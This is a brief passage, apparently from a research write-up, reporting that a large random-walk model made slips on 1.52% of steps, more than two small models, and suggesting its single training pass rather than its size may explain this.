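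The large random-walk model made such slips on 1.52% of steps, more often than either small model, even though its map was about as good as theirs. It had only one pass through the training data, compared with six for the small models, so its size may not be the cause.
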